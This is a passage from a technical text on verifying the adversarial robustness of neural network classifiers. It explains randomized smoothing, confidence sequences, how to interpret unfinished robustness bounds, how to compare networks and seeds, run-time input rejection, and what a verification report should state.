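To extend the results beyond the 300 prompts, they treat the prompts as a random sample and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share that BEAVER proves risky. Undecided prompts count as not risky, so the lower end of the interval is also a valid lower bound on the true share of risky prompts. In a test for leaked email addresses, for every model, at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution were risky, with 95% confidence. The confidence level covers only the choice of prompts, because the bounds for each prompt hold with certainty.

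### Certificates that hold with a stated confidence

Randomized smoothing uses sampling even for a single input. It adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. This procedure is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to it and not to the original network. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the most common class has probability p, the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

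σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the distance is 0.64.

The method needs no knowledge of the network's structure, so it works for networks too large for a verifier. However, the program has to estimate p. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes the usual practice, which is to draw 100,000 samples and compute a lower confidence bound on p with a 0.1% chance of error. The certified distance is therefore a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's radius with only 99.9% confidence. Over 10,000 images, up to ten certificates can be expected to be wrong, and the results don't show which ones.

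The number of samples also limits the certified distance. Even if every noisy copy gets the same class, the limit is about 1.5σ with 100 samples and about 3.8σ with 100,000.

An ordinary confidence bound is valid only for a number of samples fixed in advance, so it can't be made into an anytime method by drawing some samples, checking the bound, and drawing more if it is too low. Each extra check is another chance for a lucky run of samples to produce a false certificate. Suppose that p is really 0.5 and a program claims that p is above 0.5 as soon as enough samples agree. Each check in the table has an error rate below 5% on its own.

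| Check after | Samples that must agree | Error rate of this check alone | Chance of a false claim so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 samples | 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 8 samples | 7 | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 11 samples | 9 | 3.3% | 6.3% |

The second check already raises the total chance of a false claim above 5%. If the checks continue without limit at a fixed confidence level, a false claim eventually becomes almost certain.

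One remedy is to plan the checks in advance and divide the allowed error among them. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) uses s stages, each with fresh samples and an allowed error of α/s, where α is the total. This is valid, but the program must abstain if the last stage is inconclusive.

A confidence sequence removes this limit. It gives an interval after every sample, and the probability that all the intervals contain the true value is at least 1 − α. The program can therefore stop at any time, as with deterministic anytime bounds. One of Voráček's constructions updates the interval only when the number of samples reaches 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and allows an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)) at the k-th update. These probabilities add up to at most α however long the program runs.

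His other construction tracks an imaginary gambler for each possible value of p, who bets on the samples at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1/α is at most α, so the program rules out any value of p whose gambler does so.

Confidence sequences are somewhat wider than an ordinary confidence interval for the same number of samples, but stopping early usually saves more samples than the extra width adds. On CIFAR-10 images, Voráček measured the average number of samples needed to decide whether the smoothed classifier is certifiably robust at a given distance.

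| Distance | Four planned stages | Doubling | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

All of these are far below the usual 100,000.

If someone keeps adding images to a test set until the certified share looks good enough, an ordinary confidence interval for that share is no longer valid, even if every proof is correct. Fixing the number of images in advance or using a confidence sequence avoids this problem.

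## Deciding what an unfinished result supports

A run that stops early gives an interval that contains the robustness radius, and that interval may already be enough to answer the user's question. For example, checking whether a network tolerates changes of up to 0.02 often doesn't require the exact radius. Ranking networks takes more care, because it is easy to pick one number from each interval and treat it as the radius.

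### Checking a required distance

Suppose an application requires that no adversarial example lie within distance R of an input. The lower bound l and the upper bound u then allow one of three conclusions.

| Bounds | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| l is at least R | the network meets the requirement |
| u is at most R | the network fails the requirement |
| R lies between l and u | open |

For the collision-avoidance input with a lower bound of 0.025 and an upper bound of 0.05, the network meets a requirement of 0.02 and fails a requirement of 0.05. The bounds don't show whether it meets a requirement of 0.03.

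Ruan and colleagues give the same rule in an appendix, but their ball excludes its boundary, so their rule can be wrong when R equals u. For example, an adversarial example that changes exactly three pixels breaks a requirement that covers "up to three pixels", but not one that covers "fewer than three".

If the requirement is still open, the most useful next query is usually at R itself. With R = 0.03, bisection would try 0.0375. A proof there would settle the requirement, but an adversarial example at distance 0.036 would not. A query at 0.03 would settle it whether it returned a proof or an adversarial example.

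If time runs out first, the decision depends on which mistake would do more harm. An aircraft manufacturer would probably refuse to use the network until someone proves that it meets the requirement. That is a sensible burden of proof, but the result is still "open" and should be recorded that way. The manufacturer could also accept a weaker claim that the program has already proved, here robustness up to 0.025.

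### Failed proofs and failed attacks

A negative lower bound on the margin may come entirely from the relaxation's error, so it is not evidence that a network is weak. For the example network at a distance of 0.4, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.2, although the true smallest margin is 0.2.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false negatives" for robust inputs that a verifier fails to prove robust. Maleki and colleagues tested two incomplete verifiers on handwritten digits. A fast one proved 14% of the images robust, and a slower one with tighter relaxations proved 22%. Running the slower verifier only on images that the fast one had failed to prove raised the total to 36% and cut the time from 156 to 72 minutes. So at least 14% of the images were robust even though the slower verifier, used alone, had not proved it.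 Since 14 and 22 add up to 36, the two verifiers apparently proved no images in common. Maleki and colleagues explain that the slower verifier's solver often failed to converge. The true robust share could be as high as 48%, so 12% of the images remain undecided.

Complete verifiers have the same problem once they have a time limit, as Tjeng and colleagues point out. Whether a query times out depends on the verifier and the machine as much as on the network. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) ran three GPU verifiers on 2,500 queries about digit networks. Of these, 2,308 were solved by at least one verifier, but only 948 by all three. With five CPU verifiers, the numbers were 1,913 and 42.

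A failed attack doesn't prove safety either. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) warns that when the search space is difficult, attacks can make a network look more robust than it is. In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple's quick attack missed at least 15% of the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found.

### Replacing the interval with one number

People often want a single estimate of the radius, and the usual choice is the midpoint, (l + u)/2. Relative to the true radius, its error is largest when the radius equals l, where it is

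(u − l)/(2l).

If the radius equals u, the relative error is only (u − l)/(2u). A lower estimate can balance the two cases. The estimate 2lu/(l + u) has a relative error of

(u − l)/(u + l)

at both ends of the interval, and less in between. No other estimate has a smaller worst case, since a higher one would do worse at l and a lower one would do worse at u.

The table shows both formulas applied to an interval from the bisection of the example network and to Wu and Kwiatkowska's interval for the hammer-throw video.

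| Interval | Midpoint | Worst relative error | 2lu/(l + u) | Worst relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.475 to 0.5125 | 0.494 | 3.9% | 0.493 | 3.8% |
| 52.95 to 5670.31 | 2861.63 | 5,304% | 104.92 | 98% |

The choice hardly matters for the narrow interval. The true radius is 0.5, so the midpoint happens to be slightly closer, although its worst-case error is larger.

Neither estimate is useful for the video. The worst-case error is 98% for 104.92 and 5,304% for the other estimate. Even 98% is little better than the 100% error of an estimate of zero, and 104.92 is about 54 times too small if the true radius is near the upper bound. The geometric mean, √(lu), is about 548 and is wrong by a factor of at most 10.3 in either direction, which describes the uncertainty more fairly. Wu and Kwiatkowska note that the graph of these bounds uses different vertical scales for the two curves, so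 the space between them on the page doesn't show the size of the gap.

Knowing how the bounds were computed can also give a better estimate of the radius than the midpoint. If the upper bound came from a strong attack and the lower bound from a loose relaxation, the radius is probably closer to the upper bound, as in the example network's first interval, from 1/3 to 0.5.

### When early midpoints deserve trust

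L0-TRE's average midpoint on digit images was close to its final value after one round, and Ruan and colleagues conclude that this round gives a good approximation with very little computation. This seems right for the average over those images, but for any image whose bounds had not met after three rounds, the "final" value is itself a midpoint between bounds.

An average of estimates can be accurate even when each estimate is wrong, because the errors can cancel. Suppose two images both have an interval of 1 to 9 pixels, and their true radii are 2 and 8. Estimating each radius by the midpoint of its interval gives 5 for both, which matches the true average, but each estimate is off by 3.

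The intervals in that experiment were also narrow on average. If the lower bounds after one round were 1, an average midpoint of 1.97 means an average upper bound of about 3, so the average midpoint could be off by at most about one pixel. The same method gave VGG-16 an estimate of 15 pixels for one photograph, but a lower bound of 1 there implies an upper bound of 29, so the method's accuracy on digits is no reason to trust that estimate.

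It is best to test early midpoints on a new network before using them there. One could draw 60 images at random, record their early midpoints, and then let the program finish. If all 60 midpoints are within 10% of the true radius, there is 95% confidence that the same holds for at least 95% of images from the same source. If the program doesn't finish on an image, that image counts as a miss unless its midpoint is within 10% of every radius still possible. Leaving out unfinished images would test the midpoints only on the easy ones. A different network, verifier, time limit or distance measure requires a new test.

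### Comparing two networks

Suppose the radius at the same input lies between 1.2 and 3.0 for network A and between 2.5 and 2.9 for network B. These bounds don't prove which network is more robust, because the intervals overlap. The midpoints, 2.1 and 2.7, suggest that B is more robust, but A is if both upper bounds come from strong attacks and are close to the true radii.

The bounds prove that one network is at least as robust as another only when its lower bound is at least as high as the other's upper bound. Spending more time narrowing B's interval can't settle the comparison, because all of it lies inside A's. A query on A at 2.5 might settle it, since an adversarial example within that distance would prove that A is no more robust than B at this input. If the verifier instead proves A robust at 2.5, the two radii differ by at most 0.5, which may be close enough to call a tie.

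The same rule applies to averages and shares over a test set, where unfinished inputs have to stay in the calculation. Keeping them in also reveals a bias that arises when comparing two networks if one is easier to verify than the other. Two made-up networks illustrate this.

| Network | Certified | Survives attack |
|---|---|---|
| C, trained to be easy to verify | 55% | 57% |
| D, trained against attacks | 40% | 70% |

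C's robust accuracy is between 55% and 57% and D's is between 40% and 70%, so either network could be more robust. Reporting only the lower bounds, which are the certified shares, would favour C for being easy to verify. D would look better if only the shares that survive attack were reported, because it is hard to attack.

The choice of verifier can add to this bias. Maleki and colleagues warn that a network can get a worse result simply because its training used one kind of bound and the verifier uses another. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running several verifiers and counting an image as proved if any of them proves it.

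Training for provable robustness usually lowers accuracy on unmodified images, and the training settings control how much. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) therefore object to comparing training methods at one setting each. For each method, they searched for settings where raising either certified accuracy or accuracy on unmodified images would lower the other. Many of these settings beat the published results for the same method, which suggests that earlier researchers had not tuned their methods fully. With better tuning, recent advances looked smaller, especially at larger distances, and no method was best in every case.

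### Choosing a network without finishing every query

Someone choosing among dozens of networks doesn't need precise results for the poor ones. König, Hoos and van Rijn (2024), in *Accelerating Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing*, use a race to avoid that work:

1. Run the verifier on one image for every network still in the race.
2. Add one point for each network that the verifier proves robust.
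3. Drop every network that has fewer points than the leader.
4. Move to the next image and repeat until the images run out. If several networks remain, choose one at random.

For each network, checking starts with the images whose two highest class scores are closest, since these are the most likely to have adversarial examples nearby.

The tests covered 31 digit networks and 27 CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 images each and a limit of one hour per query. Running every query took 1,381 hours for the digit networks and 558 hours for the CIFAR-10 networks. The race took about 13 hours for each group, which was 108 times faster for the digit networks and 42 times faster for the CIFAR-10 networks, and it still ended with a network that had the highest certified share.

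But many of the networks were easy to eliminate. König reports that the verifier could not prove any image robust for 12 of the digit networks and 15 of the CIFAR-10 networks. Some digit networks were robust on every image, so no race could have eliminated them. A set of similarly robust networks would be a harder test.

The rule for dropping networks can also eliminate a much better network. If one network fails on its hardest image but is robust on the other 99, it drops out as soon as a second network passes its own hardest image, even if the second network then fails on all the others. On the CIFAR-10 networks, racing with the images in random order never chose the best network. König also tested a more cautious version that drops a network only when it is significantly worse in a statistical test, but this version was slower.

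A network can be dropped without risk of losing the best one once its upper bound, which is its number of proofs plus all its unsettled and untried images, is below the leader's number of proofs. For instance, after 60 of 100 images, a network with 5 proofs and no timeouts can reach at most 45 proofs, so it can be dropped if the leader already has 50. Running a quick attack on every network first would lower these upper bounds and remove many weak networks early.

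This rule can treat a timeout as either unsettled or failed, depending on what the user wants. The published race counts it as a failure, so it searches for the network with the highest certified share and favours networks that are easy to verify. That suits someone who needs proofs, but it may not find the network with the highest robust accuracy.

### Differences between training runs

Proving that one trained network is more robust than another gives little evidence about the methods that produced them. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten copies of a small digit network that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They did the same with a network that detects frost in images of Mars. They ran α,β-CROWN on 100 images per network, with a limit of five minutes per query.

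The digit networks had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At an ℓ∞ distance of 0.007, their certified shares averaged 54.3% but had a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For the frost networks, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. Le and Cao also looked at 11 papers on certified robustness. None gave confidence intervals, and the largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points.

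This is a good reason to train several copies before claiming that one method is better, but the comparison with those 11 papers has limits. Le and Cao used ordinary training, while the papers propose methods meant to produce provable robustness, and results from those methods may vary less. Using the distances where the standard deviation peaked also exaggerates the typical spread. Because the shares count only proofs, some of the variation may reflect how easy each network was to verify.

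Even ten seeds per method may not be enough. If the standard deviation is 11.8 points, the difference between two methods' averages has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points.

Ruan and colleagues compared seven networks that classify digits. They suggest that a batch-normalisation layer, which rescales values inside the network, may improve robustness, because one network with such a layer had a higher estimate than one without it. Each of the two was trained only once, so the difference could come from the random seeds.

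Le and Cao object to choosing the seed with the best result, partly because a network that does well by chance on some images may do worse on others. To test this, they split the 100 images into halves and compared the networks' results on each. The correlation was at least 0.966 for the digits but fell to 0.311 for the frost images. With only 50 images in each half and small differences between the frost networks, chance may partly explain the weak correlation. Someone deploying a single network can still reasonably choose the best of ten, but should measure its certified share again on images not used to choose it.

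### Rejecting inputs at run time

A program can also compute a quick lower bound for each new input and reject the input if the bound is too small. Adversarial examples often lie just across a decision boundary, so their radii tend to be small. Because the true class of a new input is unknown, the program bounds the margin of the class the network predicts.

*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* tested this in 2020. On a network small enough for complete verification, the positive quick bounds were 44% to 100% of the exact radius. A complete query took 11 seconds on average, while an incomplete one took less than a second. With a fixed threshold, one query per input is enough.

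On a convolutional digit network, a threshold of 0.01 rejected 3% of the correctly classified images, 75% of the misclassified ones, and 95% to 100% of the adversarial examples, depending on the attack. Even a 3% rejection rate can produce many false alarms, because correct answers greatly outnumber mistakes. The network's accuracy was 98.62%, so 10,000 ordinary images would include 9,862 correct answers and 138 mistakes. The last column of the table uses these numbers to estimate how many of the rejections would be false alarms.

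| Threshold | Correct answers rejected | Mistakes rejected | Share of rejections that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 2% | 66% | 68% |
| 0.010 | 3% | 75% | 74% |
| 0.012 | 8% | 89% | 87% |
| 0.016 | 24% | 100% | 94% |

At 0.010, about three in four rejections are false alarms, but accuracy on the accepted images rises from 98.6% to about 99.6%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the rejected images. A person could check 400 of them, but that isn't possible in a self-driving car. The percentages come from only 100 images per group, so the figures in the last column are rough.

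The method did worse on a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 73.66%. Correctly classified images and examples from a simple one-step attack both had an average quick radius of 0.0017. An attacker who knows about the check could evade it by moving further past the decision boundary. In the example network, the adversarial example (0.501, 0) is 0.001 from the boundary, but (0.8, 0) is 0.3 away and would pass a threshold of 0.1. The 2020 paper argues that such examples should be hard to find on accurate networks, but the experiments didn't include an attacker trying to find them.

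For small changes, though, the check gives a guarantee that holds against any attacker. Suppose someone has changed an image by at most the threshold t. The original is then within t of the image that arrives. If the verifier proves that every input within t of the arriving image gets the same class, the original gets that class too, so the change didn't affect the answer. A loose verifier causes more false alarms but doesn't weaken this guarantee. At a threshold of 0.01, the guarantee doesn't cover the one-step attacks in the 2020 tests, which made changes of 0.05 and 0.1, so their high rejection rates are only experimental results.

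*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proposes a check called Counter-Attack, which runs an adversarial attack on each arriving input. The check gives a guarantee only if the attack is exact, since an ordinary one can miss a nearby input with a different class. The paper's main argument is that evading the check is harder in the worst case than running it. The defender only has to find out whether such a nearby input exists, while the attacker has to find a misclassified input whose neighbours all get the same class. The attacker's problem belongs to a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. As with the other worst-case results, this doesn't show that attacks on a particular network are hard.

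Certified radii can also be used at run time to protect privacy, as in *Robust Privacy* (2026). An answer that is the same throughout a ball doesn't reveal which input in the ball produced it. The paper's radii come from randomized smoothing, so each has a small chance of being wrong.

### What a report should state

König notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate verifiers, which makes published results hard to compare. A report on unfinished runs should therefore give enough detail for a reader to recover the interval and repeat the work. A made-up example follows.

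| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network | digit classifier, version 3, one training seed |
| Inputs | 100 test images chosen at random before any runs |
| Distance measure | ℓ∞, with pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Verifier | Verifier V, version 2.1, default settings |
| Time and hardware | 5 minutes per query, one H100 GPU |
| Proved robust at 0.02 | 61 images |
| Adversarial example within 0.02 | 24 images, all checked on the deployed program |
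| Misclassified without any change | 2 images |
| Unfinished at 0.02 | 13 images, all timeouts |
| Robust accuracy at 0.02 | between 61% and 74% of these images |
| Mean radius | between 0.019 and 0.026, counting misclassified images as 0 |
| Estimate, not proved | mean radius of 0.0225 (midpoint) |
| Limits of the proofs | no certificates; rounding errors not covered |

The version number matters because some versions had bugs, later fixed, that produced false proofs. The bounds for each image belong in an accompanying file so that readers who require a different distance can apply the rule from the start of this section.

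These results show that, apart from possible rounding errors, 61 of the 100 images are robust at 0.02, 26 are not, and 13 are undecided. It would therefore be wrong to call the network "61% robust" or "74% robust".
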